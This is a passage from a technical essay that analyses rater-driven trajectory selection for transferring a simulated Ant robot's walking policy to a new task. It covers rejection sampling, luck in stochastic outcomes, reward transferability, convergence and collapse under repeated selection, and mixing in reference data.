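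Returning a random fraction β of the discarded trajectories to the training set raises a trajectory's chance of inclusion from *a*, the probability that a rater keeps it, to *a* + β(1 − *a*). At β = 0.2, a trajectory that the rater would keep only 5% of the time enters the training set 24% of the time. If raters discard 50 trajectories from a batch of 100, ten return, and rejected trajectories make up one sixth of the training set.

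With returned trajectories, the kept set would no longer follow the target distribution, even with an ideal rater. Returning trajectories also slows the transfer. With β = 0.2, a behaviour's share can grow by a factor of at most 1.67 per round, down from 2, so slow walks would need at least six rounds instead of five to go from 1% to 20%. Returned trajectories preserve some variety, but Jing and colleagues leave β out of their convergence argument.

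The stopping rule depends only on how much the raters discard. With ε = 0.05 and a batch of 100, the loop ends once they discard four or fewer, ignoring any returned runs. Few discards could mean that the policy has learned the target task, but they could also mean that the raters are lenient or that all the walks are equally mediocre and none stands out.

The first step of each round also requires many runs that nobody judges. In a simulator these runs use only computing time, but on a physical robot they would take hours of operation and cause wear.

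### Does any policy produce the kept set?

Jing and colleagues prove a lemma that the rebuilt policy reproduces the distribution of the kept trajectories. They assume that an expert policy π_E produced the kept set. They then write the probability of a trajectory as a product of action probabilities and dynamics, and note that this product is the same for the kept set and for new runs of π_E in the same environment.

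This is correct, but it assumes that some policy could have produced the kept behaviours on its own. That assumption most needs checking, because a policy and a rater produced them together and there may be no such policy.

A rebuilt policy can fail for lack of memory even when the environment is deterministic. Suppose a robot passes two forks, and the paths from the first rejoin before the second. The source policy turns left or right at random each time, and the raters keep only runs that turn the same way at both forks. At the second fork, half of the kept runs turn left and half turn right. A policy that depends only on the current state can do no better than choose at random there, so half of its runs will combine a left turn with a right turn, although raters rejected every such run. Including the history in the state solves this problem, and *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*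 allows for it.

With a suitable state and deterministic dynamics, copying does work. The same paper shows that a policy with the kept runs' action probabilities then also visits the same states equally often. It bounds the gap in success rate between a trained policy and an exact copy by

$$\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$$

where Δ is the excess prediction error on the kept runs and M, a different quantity from the rejection-sampling constant, is the largest ratio between how often the kept runs visit a state and how often the exact copy does. Under deterministic dynamics M is 1, so a policy that predicts the kept actions well will also perform well.

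### Selecting on luck

When chance affects the outcome, some kept runs may have succeeded through luck that no policy can repeat, so a policy that copies them can get very different results. In a made-up example, the source policy chooses a safe or a risky action equally often. Half of the risky runs end in excellent results and half in crashes. Raters keep 20% of the safe runs, all the excellent runs and none of the crashes.

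| Outcome | Source, per 1,000 runs | Kept | Copied policy, per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 500 | 100 | 286 |
| Risky, excellent | 250 | 250 | 357 |
| Risky, crash | 250 | 0 | 357 |

The policy took the risk in 250 of the 350 kept runs, so the copied policy takes it 71% of the time. It crashes half the times it takes the risk, so the crash rate rises from 25% to 36% even though the raters rejected every crash.

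*You Can't Count on Luck* shows that a policy that copies runs with a certain outcome can reliably achieve that outcome if and only if selecting on the outcome doesn't change the probabilities of the states that follow, given the actions taken so far. The example violates this condition because a risky action leads to a crash half the time in the source runs but never in the kept ones.

Raters would keep 41% of the copied policy's runs, compared with 35% of the source's, so by this measure the copy has still improved. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* proves that copying successful runs exactly never lowers the success rate, which here is the share of runs that raters keep. But a crash and a discarded safe run count the same in keep-or-discard feedback, so raters have no way to show if they consider a crash much worse than a dull but safe walk.

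The cap on discards would reduce the effect. If raters could discard only 500 runs, they could reject the 250 crashes and 250 of the safe runs. The kept set would then contain equal numbers of safe and risky runs, and the copied policy would crash 25% of the time, as often as the source policy.

Adversarial training can behave differently from copying because its discriminator also receives the states that follow an action. The kept set has no crash states, so a well-trained discriminator of the kind Jing and colleagues use gives those states a very high cost. The policy may then learn to avoid the risk altogether. GAIL penalises crash states less severely because its divergence is bounded. If the entropy term is ignored, the policy that minimises this divergence in this example still takes the risk in about two thirds of runs. No method can reproduce the kept set, in which 71% of results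 are excellent and none are crashes.

Repeated copying makes matters worse if the raters keep the same standards. The odds of the risky action grow by a factor of 2.5 each round, which brings its share to 86% after the second. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, for a broad class of problems, repetition leads to the best policy among those using only actions the source already takes. In the example, where "best" means most likely to satisfy the raters, that policy always takes the risky action and crashes in half of its runs.

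The remedy in *You Can't Count on Luck* is ESPER, a method that groups trajectories so that a trajectory's group doesn't help predict what the environment does next, then scores each trajectory by its group's average result. On the paper's gambling task, the best average reward rose from −0.02 to 1.0, the maximum. It rose from 0.8 to 0.99 in Connect Four against a random opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) warns that learned summaries of a run have the same problem if they still contain information about chance events. Raters could apply the same idea by watching several runs of each choice together before deciding which choice to keep.

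Chance can distort the learned cost as well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the value that exact inference assigns to an action with random consequences:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \tau \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[e^{V(s')/\tau}\right]$$

Here V(s′) is the value of the next state and τ is a temperature, not a trajectory. Take a gamble worth 2 or −2 with equal probability. Its average is 0, but with τ = 1 the formula gives it a value of 1.33, so the agent would prefer it to a guaranteed reward of 1. Holding the dynamics fixed, as described earlier, removes this bias.

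*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends *causal entropy* for random environments. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the choice of actions, while the ordinary entropy of a trajectory also includes the environment's randomness. Jing and colleagues use the ordinary entropy, which makes no difference in a deterministic simulator but could on a physical robot.

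### When a recovered cost carries over

Jing and colleagues conclude that their method learns both a cost function and a policy for the target task. If that were so, an engineer could use the cost function to train a new policy for a robot with different legs or for a slippery floor.

The obstacle is that many rewards lead to the same best policy. Fu and colleagues build on a 1999 result about *reward shaping*, which adds to the reward a term of the form

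$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The term might pay the Ant for approaching a landmark and charge it for moving away. It never changes which policy is best, so demonstrations cannot show whether the reward contains it. But a reward that depends on state and action attaches the payment to the action that used to lead towards the landmark. If that action now leads elsewhere, the payment rewards the wrong thing.

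Fu and colleagues saw this in a small maze where the agent had to pass a wall on the left during training and on the right in the test. Rewards learned from states and actions led the agent along the old route, which was now blocked. The final cost in Jing and colleagues' scheme also depends on both states and actions, so it should fail in the same way. Their experiments did not test this because the environment stayed the same.

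AIRL separates the goal from the shaping by restricting the learned reward to

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The *h* terms can absorb the shaping, leaving *g* to represent the goal. Fu and colleagues prove that *g* equals the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state. Their proof also requires a *decomposability condition*, which is that chains of linked states must connect all states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. A reward recovered this way works under any dynamics. They also prove that only rewards that depend on the state alone can do so.

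In their hardest test, the researchers used demonstrations to train an Ant to run forward, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With a policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward, the disabled Ant learned to turn and crawl with its hind legs. This policy scored 130 on average, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. A GAIL policy transferred directly from the intact Ant scored −59 and did not move the disabled Ant forward.

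Restricting the reward to depend only on the state lowers performance when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, state-only AIRL scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version. The restriction also limits what raters can teach. The Ant's state includes its velocity, so a state-only reward can express a preferred direction, but it can't express a preference for smaller joint torques, because that depends on the actions.

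Observing behaviour in more than one environment can also resolve the ambiguity. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that observing two experts under sufficiently different dynamics is enough to recover a reward that transfers to any dynamics. Observing a single expert guarantees transfer only for small changes in dynamics.

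*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies which environments to collect demonstrations in. In any one environment, some changes to the reward don't affect the best policy, so no number of demonstrations there can reveal them. The algorithm first cycles through the available environments, then asks for demonstrations wherever they would add the most information about the reward. After n rounds, the error on the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, however many environments there are. In experiments, the algorithm needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The theory requires a reward that is a weighted sum of known features and an expert who acts optimally apart from a known degree of randomness. If the expert falls short of that, there remains an additional error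 proportional to the shortfall.

For task transfer, this suggests that raters should select walks on at least two different floors, and that a single cost function should fit the walks kept on all of them. The guarantees wouldn't apply at first, because they assume demonstrations from an expert who already pursues the target reward, and the early kept sets still consist largely of behaviour carried over from the source policy.

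## Does repeated selection converge, and to what?

Raters may discard at most half of each batch, so most transfers take several rounds, and the result depends on where those rounds lead. Jing and colleagues describe a round of selection by the update

$$p_{i+1}(\tau) \propto p_i(\tau)\, e^{-C_h(\tau)}$$

where pᵢ is the distribution of trajectories after i selections and C_h is the hidden cost. They claim that the average of −C_h rises with every round and that the distribution converges to the target policy's. The average does rise, and the proof is short. Convergence to the target, however, requires the rater to update the hidden cost as the policy changes, and the simulated rater in their experiments did not do so.

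### Why the average score rises

Let u(τ) = −C_h(τ) be the score of a trajectory. Selection multiplies each trajectory's probability by e^u and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If p is the distribution before selection and p′ the distribution after it, the average score changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{p'}[u]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[u] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_p[u\,e^{u}]-\mathbb{E}_p[u]\,\mathbb{E}_p[e^{u}]}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{u}]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_p(u,e^{u})}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{u}]}$$

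The denominator is positive, so only the covariance matters. If τ and τ′ are two independent draws from p, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_p(u,e^{u}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(u(\tau)-u(\tau')\right)\left(e^{u(\tau)}-e^{u(\tau')}\right)\right]$$

The trajectory with the higher u also has the higher e^u, so the two brackets always have the same sign and their product is never negative. The covariance is zero only if every trajectory the policy produces has the same score, and otherwise the average score rises.

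Jing and colleagues only sketch a proof. Unlike the covariance argument, which involves no approximation, their sketch uses a linear expansion of the cost that replaces e^u with 1 + u. This is accurate only when the scores are close to zero. In the three-gait example, the linear version predicts a first-round gain of about 0.07, and the actual gain is 0.088.

The proof concerns the average over all batches a policy could produce. When a rater keeps each run with some probability, the kept runs can still, by chance, score worse than the batch they came from.

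### How a fixed rule overshoots the target

The policy can overshoot the target even if its score rises every round. Jing and colleagues first define the hidden cost as the target cost minus the *current* policy's cost. With this definition, one exact round turns the source distribution into the target distribution. The hidden cost is then the same for every trajectory, so the rater keeps them all and the loop ends. The cap on discards may spread the transfer over more rounds, but the policy still stops at the target.

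The convergence argument and the experiments, however, use the target cost minus the *source* cost in every round. Under this fixed rule, a distribution stays the same only if all its trajectories have the same hidden cost. The target distribution meets this condition only if the source and target costs differ by a constant, in which case the two tasks are the same and no transfer is needed.

In the three-gait example, the fixed rule instead multiplies the shares of fast, medium and slow walks by 0.83, 1 and 2 in every round and rescales them. Jing and colleagues don't carry out this calculation, but it follows from their update. The costs in the table are the negative logarithms of the source and target probabilities.

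| Selections | Fast | Medium | Slow | Average hidden cost | Average target cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | −0.05 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.373 | 0.269 | 0.358 | −0.18 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 0.240 | 0.207 | 0.553 | −0.34 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | −0.69 | 1.61 |

The policy matches the target policy after one selection, but further selections move it away. After ten selections, it almost always walks slowly, although slow walking is the rarest gait under the target policy. The average hidden cost falls with each selection, as the proof requires, while the average target cost rises. Even the first selection raises the target cost, because the target distribution is more varied than the source and includes more of the higher-cost gait.

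Applying the fixed rule n times gives

$$p_n(\tau)\propto e^{-C_{\text{source}}(\tau)}\,e^{-nC_h(\tau)} = e^{-\left[\,nC_{\text{target}}(\tau)-(n-1)C_{\text{source}}(\tau)\right]}$$

so the policy behaves as if its cost were n times the target cost minus n − 1 times the source cost. Anything that costs the same in both tasks, such as large joint torques, keeps its normal weight. A cost that exists only in the target task counts n times. A cost that exists only in the source task gets a negative weight, so the policy is drawn towards behaviour that the source task penalised.

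Repeated selection can favour behaviour that is bad at both tasks. Suppose a good run costs 1 on either task, while a clumsy run costs 10 on the source task and 8 on the target task. The source policy produces about 8,100 good runs for every clumsy one, and the target policy should produce about 1,100. The hidden cost is −2 for the clumsy run and 0 for the good run, so each selection multiplies the odds of the clumsy run by 7.4. After five selections, the clumsy run is 2.7 times as common as the good one.

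The learned cost also overshoots, because the algorithm fits it to the kept runs. After five selections with perfect retraining, it would be five times the target cost minus four times the source cost. Under a fixed rule, the learned cost equals the target cost only after exactly one selection, although Jing and colleagues conclude that their method recovers the target cost.

The paper's stopping rule does not detect the problem. When the three-gait policy already matches the target, the fixed rule still discards 44% of the batch. With ε = 0.05 and no returned runs, the loop ends only once about 93% of the walks are slow.

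### A convergence result for a different update

For both the update and its convergence, Jing and colleagues cite Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*. The update in that paper is

$$\pi_{i+1}(a\mid s)\propto e^{\,Q^{\pi_i}_{\text{soft}}(s,a)}$$

where the soft Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the rewards and policy entropy expected afterwards. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that this update never lowers the soft Q-value of any action in any state.

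The update here replaces the old policy, whereas selection multiplies the old distribution by a factor. The difference is clearest when the only decision is which gait to use. If the reward is minus the target cost, a gait's soft Q-value is its reward, so one round of the update gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from any starting policy, and further rounds don't change them. The convergence result therefore doesn't carry over to repeated selection with a fixed rule.

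### Why the experiments did not reveal this

Jing and colleagues report that their policies adapted within four to six rounds and performed nearly as well as policies trained directly on the target task. They measured performance by average target return, which does not show whether the policy's distribution stopped at the target or went past it.

When the goal changes, going past the target can even help. Suppose the Ant's source reward is its speed in any direction, and its target reward is its speed in a chosen direction, with everything else the same. A walk in the chosen direction gets the same reward on both tasks, so its hidden cost is 0. A walk in the opposite direction at one metre per second has a hidden cost of 2 per step. Repeated selection removes walks in the wrong direction and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions, which raises the average target return.

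As a side effect, repeated selection keeps runs in which the Ant stands still. Such an Ant earns nothing from speed on either task, so its hidden cost is 0, the same as for an Ant that heads exactly the right way. If 10% of the source runs head exactly the right way and 1% stand still, the final policy stands still in about 9% of its runs.

A simulated rater could avoid the overshoot by recalculating the hidden cost in every round. A program can do this in a deterministic simulator because the starting position and the policy's action probabilities determine how likely each run is, but a person watching recordings doesn't have those probabilities.

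### Picking the best of K

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies repeated selection when raters' preferences stay the same. Its main example is image generation. Midjourney shows a user four images for a prompt, the user picks one to enlarge, and a public dataset collects the enlarged images, which can later serve as training data. The mathematics also applies to policies and trajectories if retraining can reproduce any distribution.

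In each round, the current policy produces K independent trajectories and the rater picks one by the Luce rule. The next policy trains only on the picks. Its distribution is

$$p_{t+1}(\tau)=p_t(\tau)\,H_K(\tau),\qquad H_K(\tau)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K e^{r(\tau)}}{e^{r(\tau)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}e^{r(\tau_j)}}\right]$$

where r is the rater's reward and the average is over the other K − 1 trajectories in the pool. The fraction without the K is the chance that τ wins against those rivals. The factor K is there because τ could have been any of the K trajectories.

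H_K is always less than K, so no behaviour's share can grow more than K-fold in one round. With pairs (K = 2), a share can at most double. Jing and colleagues' cap on discards imposes the same limit.

As K grows, the average of e^r over the pool approaches its average under the policy, and the update simplifies to

$$p_{t+1}(\tau)=p_t(\tau)\,\frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

This is the fixed rule from the previous example, with r in place of −C_h. Overshooting the target is therefore a special case of what repeated selection does under any fixed preference.

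Suppose the rater prefers slow walks, so that e^r is 1 for fast, 2 for medium and 4 for slow ones. The source policy is the same as before. One round gives these shares:

| Pool size | Fast | Medium | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source policy | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| K = 2 | 50.4% | 35.0% | 14.6% |
| K = 4 | 44.2% | 37.1% | 18.7% |
| K infinite | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25.0% |

This rater would have the strongest effect with an infinite pool of walks, which nobody could look at. A pool of four produces more than half of that effect. After ten rounds, slow walks make up 87% of the output with pairs and 99.7% with an infinite pool.

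### How much each round gains

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}\left[e^{r}\right]}{e^{r_*}}$$

where r* is the highest reward that the first policy can reach. The proof writes the gain as an average of squared differences between the values of e^r in a pool, which cannot be negative. (Some inequality signs in the printed proof point the wrong way, but the result is correct.)

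In the three-gait example, e^r has an average of 1.6 and a variance of 0.84 under the source policy. The formula guarantees that this average rises by at least 0.105 with pairs and 0.21 with an infinite pool. The actual gains are 0.188 and 0.525. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) gives a tighter bound for the infinite pool, the variance divided by the current average. Here that is 0.84/1.6 = 0.525, which equals the actual gain. The bound is exact whenever raters share one fixed reward, because an infinite pool weights each trajectory in proportion to e^r.

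Progress therefore depends on the walks differing in quality. When they are all about equally good, selecting among them improves the policy only slightly. Selection also removes these differences, so the gains shrink as the policy improves.

The covariance argument also shows that the average of r itself rises for any pool size of two or more, because H_K increases with a trajectory's reward and can replace e^u in the proof.

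### Convergence to the best available behaviour

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that, as the rounds continue, the average of e^r approaches its maximum and its variance approaches zero. If the first policy has a positive probability of producing a trajectory with the top reward r*, the whole distribution converges to

$$p_*(\tau)=\frac{p_0(\tau)\,\mathbf{1}[r(\tau)=r_*]}{P_0(r=r_*)}$$

The limit p* is the first policy's distribution restricted to its highest-rated behaviours. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of p_t from p* is minus the logarithm of the share of top-rated behaviours in p_t. In the example, with an infinite pool, this divergence falls from 2.30 to 1.39 after one round and to 0.003 after ten.

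Repeated selection converges to the highest reward that the first policy can reach. If people prefer slow walks but the first policy never walks slowly, selection converges to medium-speed walks.

Behaviours with equal rewards keep their relative proportions because the update treats them identically. Suppose two slow gaits share the highest reward, and the source policy produces them in 8% and 2% of its runs. The final policy produces them in 80% and 20% of its runs. Collapse therefore removes all variety in reward but can leave some in behaviour. If the preferences distinguish finely between behaviours, exact ties are rare and little variety remains.

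When rewards vary continuously, any exact value may have zero probability. For example, if a rater prefers one precise walking speed, the source policy almost never produces exactly that speed. The average of e^r still approaches its maximum, but the formula no longer defines a distribution p*. Selection concentrates the policy on an ever narrower range around the preferred speed.

A policy stops changing when all the behaviours it produces have the same reward. An Ant that only walks fast therefore stays that way, even if the rater would prefer slow walks, because it never produces a slow walk to select. But this state is unstable. If even one run in a thousand is slow, repeated selection eventually makes slow walks the norm.

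Convergence can take many rounds. With an infinite pool, the odds of the better of two behaviours over the worse grow by a factor of e^d per round, where d is the difference in reward. If the better behaviour starts at 1% of runs and d is 0.1, it takes 46 rounds to reach 50%. Selecting from pairs takes even longer.

Ferbach and colleagues observed collapse in an image generator pretrained on ten classes of small images. In each round, the model produced 50,000 images, and a simulated rater picked 2,500 of them from pools. The rater's reward for an image was five times the probability, according to a separate classifier, that it showed an airplane. Over ten rounds, airplanes came to dominate the output.

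In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. This reward was meant to favor no class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the shares of the ten classes drifted apart. Similarly, a rater who asks only for steady walks may eventually remove all the fast ones if slow walks look steadier. These experiments used a program as the rater, so they illustrate the theorem but don't test whether people choose this way.

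### What t rounds amount to

Applying the infinite-pool update t times gives

$$p_t(\tau)\propto p_0(\tau)\,e^{\,t\,r(\tau)}$$

Korbak and colleagues give a formula for the policy that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy. It has the same form, with the reward divided by the penalty weight. Ferbach and colleagues therefore conclude that t rounds of selection are equivalent to maximising the reward with a penalty weight of 1/t, so ten rounds correspond to a weight of 0.1.

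The number of rounds limits how far the policy moves from where it started, as a penalty would, even though the rater never states a reward and nobody sets a penalty. Stopping early keeps the policy close to its starting point, and each further round loosens that limit. In the example, slow walks make up 25% of all walks after one round and 47% after two, so someone who wants a roughly even mixture of slow and other walks should stop after the second.

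The equivalence is exact only for an infinite pool. A smaller pool size K changes the policy less per round, and Ferbach and colleagues describe a small K as a form of regularisation. A small K slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

The formula also shows that the scheme of Jing and colleagues is exact when the penalty weight is 1, because the target distribution is then the solution with −C_h as the reward. A fixed rule reaches this weight after the first selection, and each further selection weakens the penalty.

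### Policies in a random environment

Ferbach and colleagues' theorem concerns distributions of finished samples, which a policy in a random environment may be unable to reproduce. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, prove a similar result for policies. In reward-weighted regression, the new policy imitates the old one's actions and gives more weight to those followed by a high return. The update is

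$$\pi_{n+1}(a\mid s)=\pi_n(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q^{\pi_n}(s,a)}{V^{\pi_n}(s)}$$

Q is the average return after taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V is the average of Q over the policy's actions. If three actions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and Q-values of 1, 2 and 4, one update changes the probabilities to 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, the same numbers as for the gaits.

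Štrupl and colleagues show that the update never lowers V in any state, and raises it wherever the policy's actions have different Q values. Repeating the update leads to the best possible policy. With finitely many states and actions, a bound on the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. As with selection, an action that the first policy never takes keeps zero probability.

This update weights actions by their average return, so lucky and unlucky outcomes of the same action balance out. The Luce rule instead uses exponentials of the reward, so a lucky outcome raises the average weight more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. In the earlier choice between a guaranteed reward of 1 and a gamble on 2 or −2, the average e^r is 2.72 for the safe option and 3.76 for the gamble. If an infinite-pool rater judges finished runs and the policy copies the chosen actions, the odds of gambling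 grow by a factor of 1.38 per round, and the policy converges to always gambling.

Štrupl and colleagues disprove a related claim from earlier work that certain increasing transformations of the reward, often exponential ones, leave the best policy unchanged. They therefore allow only linear transformations, which they use to make all rewards positive.

Even a linear transformation affects the speed of convergence. Adding 10 to each of the three Q-values keeps their order, but the best action's share then rises from 10% to only 12% in one round, instead of to 25%. Luce choices don't have this problem.

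### A fragile end point

Small errors in the rater's preferences can completely change the final policy. Zhao and colleagues prove that if some behaviours have close to the top reward, a small change to the rewards can produce a limit that shares no behaviour with the original limit. For example, if two gaits have rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, selection eventually eliminates the second, but raising the second gait's reward by 0.02 causes selection to eliminate the first instead.

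This result describes the limit of repeated selection. With rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, ten rounds of selection from an infinite pool change the odds between the gaits by only about 10%. The result therefore gives reason to doubt that the limit describes what people want, but it is less of a concern for a transfer that ends after a few rounds.

Raters may also get used to what they see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a rater whose taste shifts towards the features of the current output. In that model, selection can end at *any* single behaviour, where the policy produces only that behaviour and the rater's taste is aligned with it. If the Ant's raters come to like fast walks because they mostly see them, selection can settle on fast walks even if the raters would have preferred slow ones at first.

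The paper proves convergence to such an end point only from nearby starting conditions. Convergence is guaranteed from a larger region if the behaviour has a bigger advantage over its competitors once the taste has adapted to it. Larger pools speed up the process. Whether people's tastes adapt this way is an empirical question, but the virtual dog experiment at least suggests that their judgements depend on the learner's past behaviour.

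Collapse also depends on training only on choices made according to a single standard. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) shows that using several competing reward functions can preserve variety under certain conditions, and mixing in data from a reference distribution can also help.

### Matching a distribution or finding the best behaviour

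Task transfer can aim to match a target distribution, such as 50% fast, 30% medium and 20% slow walks, or to find the behaviour the rater likes best. Matching a distribution requires the density-ratio rule, with a hidden cost function that changes as the policy does. Repeated selection with fixed preferences finds the rater's favourite behaviour, and the rater doesn't need to know how often the policy produces each behaviour.

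Jing and colleagues prove that the average score rises, which suits the search for the best behaviour, but they claim convergence to a distribution. A fixed rule makes the average score rise but doesn't give that convergence. This may not matter for a robot with one job, since few people would want an Ant that walks in the wrong direction 5% of the time to match the distribution.

The two goals are the same when raters keep every walk in the right direction and discard all others. After one exact round, the raters have nothing left to discard, so there is no overshoot.

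Variety is more useful when the policy will later be adapted to another task. Haarnoja and colleagues pretrained a simulated four-legged robot to move fast in any direction, then fine-tuned it in hallways and a U-shaped maze. A policy that had learned to run in many directions adapted faster than one trained from scratch by DDPG, a standard algorithm for deterministic policies. Pretraining with DDPG produced a policy that ran in one arbitrary direction and was a poor starting point for the new tasks. An Ant policy that runs in only one direction would have the same problem if the user later wanted the Ant to turn around.

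### What the proofs idealise

Ferbach and colleagues' theorems for the case without reference data assume that the next policy exactly reproduces the distribution of the picks, which requires unlimited samples and a model that can represent any distribution. Zhao and colleagues likewise analyse the loop at the level of whole populations. Štrupl and colleagues' proof excludes function approximation, so it doesn't cover neural network policies.

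Finite batches matter most for rare behaviours. Suppose 1% of the source policy's walks are slow and the rater likes those best. In theory, repeated selection always converges to slow walks. But a batch of 100 can easily contain none, and a policy retrained on that batch may stop producing them, in which case selection converges to whichever remaining walks the rater likes best.

A neural network generalises from the kept runs, so it may produce gaits that were absent from the batch, some of them better than anything the source policy did. This is impossible in the setting the theorems describe, because selection alone can never give a positive probability to a behaviour that had none. Retraining errors can offset the gain from selection. Jing and colleagues' argument requires the algorithm to recover the improved distribution exactly in every round. Near the end, when each selection gains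 little, even a small error can make the next policy worse than the last.

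## What keeps repeated selection from collapsing?

If raters' preferences stay fixed, repeated selection ends with a policy that produces only the behaviours they like best. Weaker selection only delays this. Preventing it requires a source of variety that selection cannot use up, such as old recordings or the source policy.

### Returning some of the discarded runs

Jing and colleagues return a random fraction β of the discarded runs to the training set. If raters keep a run with the same probability *a*(τ) in every round, the update becomes

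$$p_{t+1}(\tau)\propto p_t(\tau)\,\left[\beta+(1-\beta)\,a(\tau)\right]$$

The bracketed term is a run's chance of inclusion. For any β below 1, this chance is highest for the runs raters are most likely to keep, so those runs still become more common relative to all the others in every round. The limit is therefore the same as without returned runs.

For the earlier rater who prefers slow walks, e^r is 1 for fast walks, 2 for medium ones and 4 for slow ones. In keep-or-discard form, this rater keeps a quarter of the fast walks, half of the medium ones and all of the slow ones. The source policy again produces 60% fast, 30% medium and 10% slow walks. If we ignore the cap on discards, slow walks exceed 99% of the output after 9 rounds with β = 0, 12 with β = 0.2, 20 with β = 0.5 and 113 with β = 0.9.

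Returned runs can't stop the collapse because they come from the current policy. Once fast walks are rare, the discard pile has few to return. But returning runs slows selection, which may be enough for a transfer that takes only a few rounds. After five rounds, slow walks make up 91% of the output with no returned runs (β = 0) but 44% with β = 0.5. Returned runs also give some protection against careless raters, since a run that a rater discards by mistake still has a chance β of reaching the training set.

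### Mixing in a fixed reference distribution

A stronger remedy is to add the same outside data in every round. A share α of each training set comes from a fixed *reference distribution*, and the raters' picks make up the rest:

$$p_{t+1}(\tau)=\alpha\,p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)+(1-\alpha)\,p_t(\tau)\,H_K(\tau)$$

H_K is the selection factor for a pool of K candidates, as before. Ferbach and colleagues use real data or the first model's output as the reference. For the Ant, the reference could be recordings of the source policy that an engineer makes once, before the first round.

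No behaviour's share can now fall below α times its share in the reference. With α = 0.5 and the source policy as the reference, at least 30% of the Ant's walks stay fast, however much the raters dislike fast ones.

Zhao and colleagues give the end point for an infinite pool. Setting the old and new distributions equal and solving gives

$$p_*(\tau)=\frac{\alpha\,p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}{1-(1-\alpha)\,e^{r(\tau)}/c}$$

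where c is the average of e^r under p* itself. In practice, one finds c by trying values until the probabilities add up to 1. For the rater who prefers slow walks, the end points are as follows:

| Reference share α | Fast | Medium | Slow | Average e^r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 8.0% | 5.9% | 86.1% | 3.64 |
| 0.25 | 19.7% | 14.5% | 65.8% | 3.12 |
| 0.5 | 38.2% | 26.3% | 35.5% | 2.33 |
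| 0.75 | 52.2% | 31.1% | 16.7% | 1.81 |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.60 |

With α = 0.5, slow walks go from 10% to 17.5% in the first round and reach 35.3% after ten, close to their final share. Further selection changes almost nothing, so nobody has to stop the loop at the right moment. However, the average reward is lower than selection alone would reach.

Both papers prove that the average of e^r stays above its starting value when the first policy is the reference. Their bounds are conservative. At α = 0.5 in this example, the bound from Zhao and colleagues guarantees an eventual gain of at least 0.105, while the actual gain is 0.73.

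### How much reference data is enough

Zhao and colleagues analyse four cases, according to whether the pool is finite and whether the training data include a reference:

| Pool | Reference | Where the loop ends | Effect of small errors in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | None | Only the top-rated behaviours | Can replace the end point completely |
| Infinite | None | Only the top-rated behaviours | Can replace the end point completely |
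| Finite | Share α | A single mixture, if α > 1 − 1/K | Bounded in proportion to the error |
| Infinite | Share α | The mixture given by the formula, under a weaker condition on α | Vanishes as the error does |

The threshold for finite pools follows from comparing two policies. Suppose their runs, paired as closely as possible, differ in a fraction d of pairs. Two pools of K paired runs then differ somewhere with probability at most Kd, and when the pools are identical, the rater can make the same pick from both. Selection can therefore magnify the difference between the policies by a factor of at most K. Mixing multiplies the difference by 1 − α, because both training sets contain the same reference data. If K(1 − α) is below 1, each round multiplies the difference between the current policy and the end point by at most K(1 − α), so the difference shrinks wherever the loop started.

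Pairs therefore need more than 50% reference data, pools of four more than 75%, and pools of eight more than 87.5%. With pairs and α = 0.6, the factor is 0.8, so ten rounds leave at most 11% of the initial distance.

Ferbach and colleagues had already found the same threshold, but they proved only that the policy stays within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the reference if it starts there, not that it converges. With pairs and α = 0.6, their bound is log 3, because no behaviour can become more than three times as common as in the reference. If a behaviour is at that limit, selection can at most double its share, to six times the reference share, so its share of the mixture is at most 0.6 + 0.4 × 6 = 3 times the reference share.

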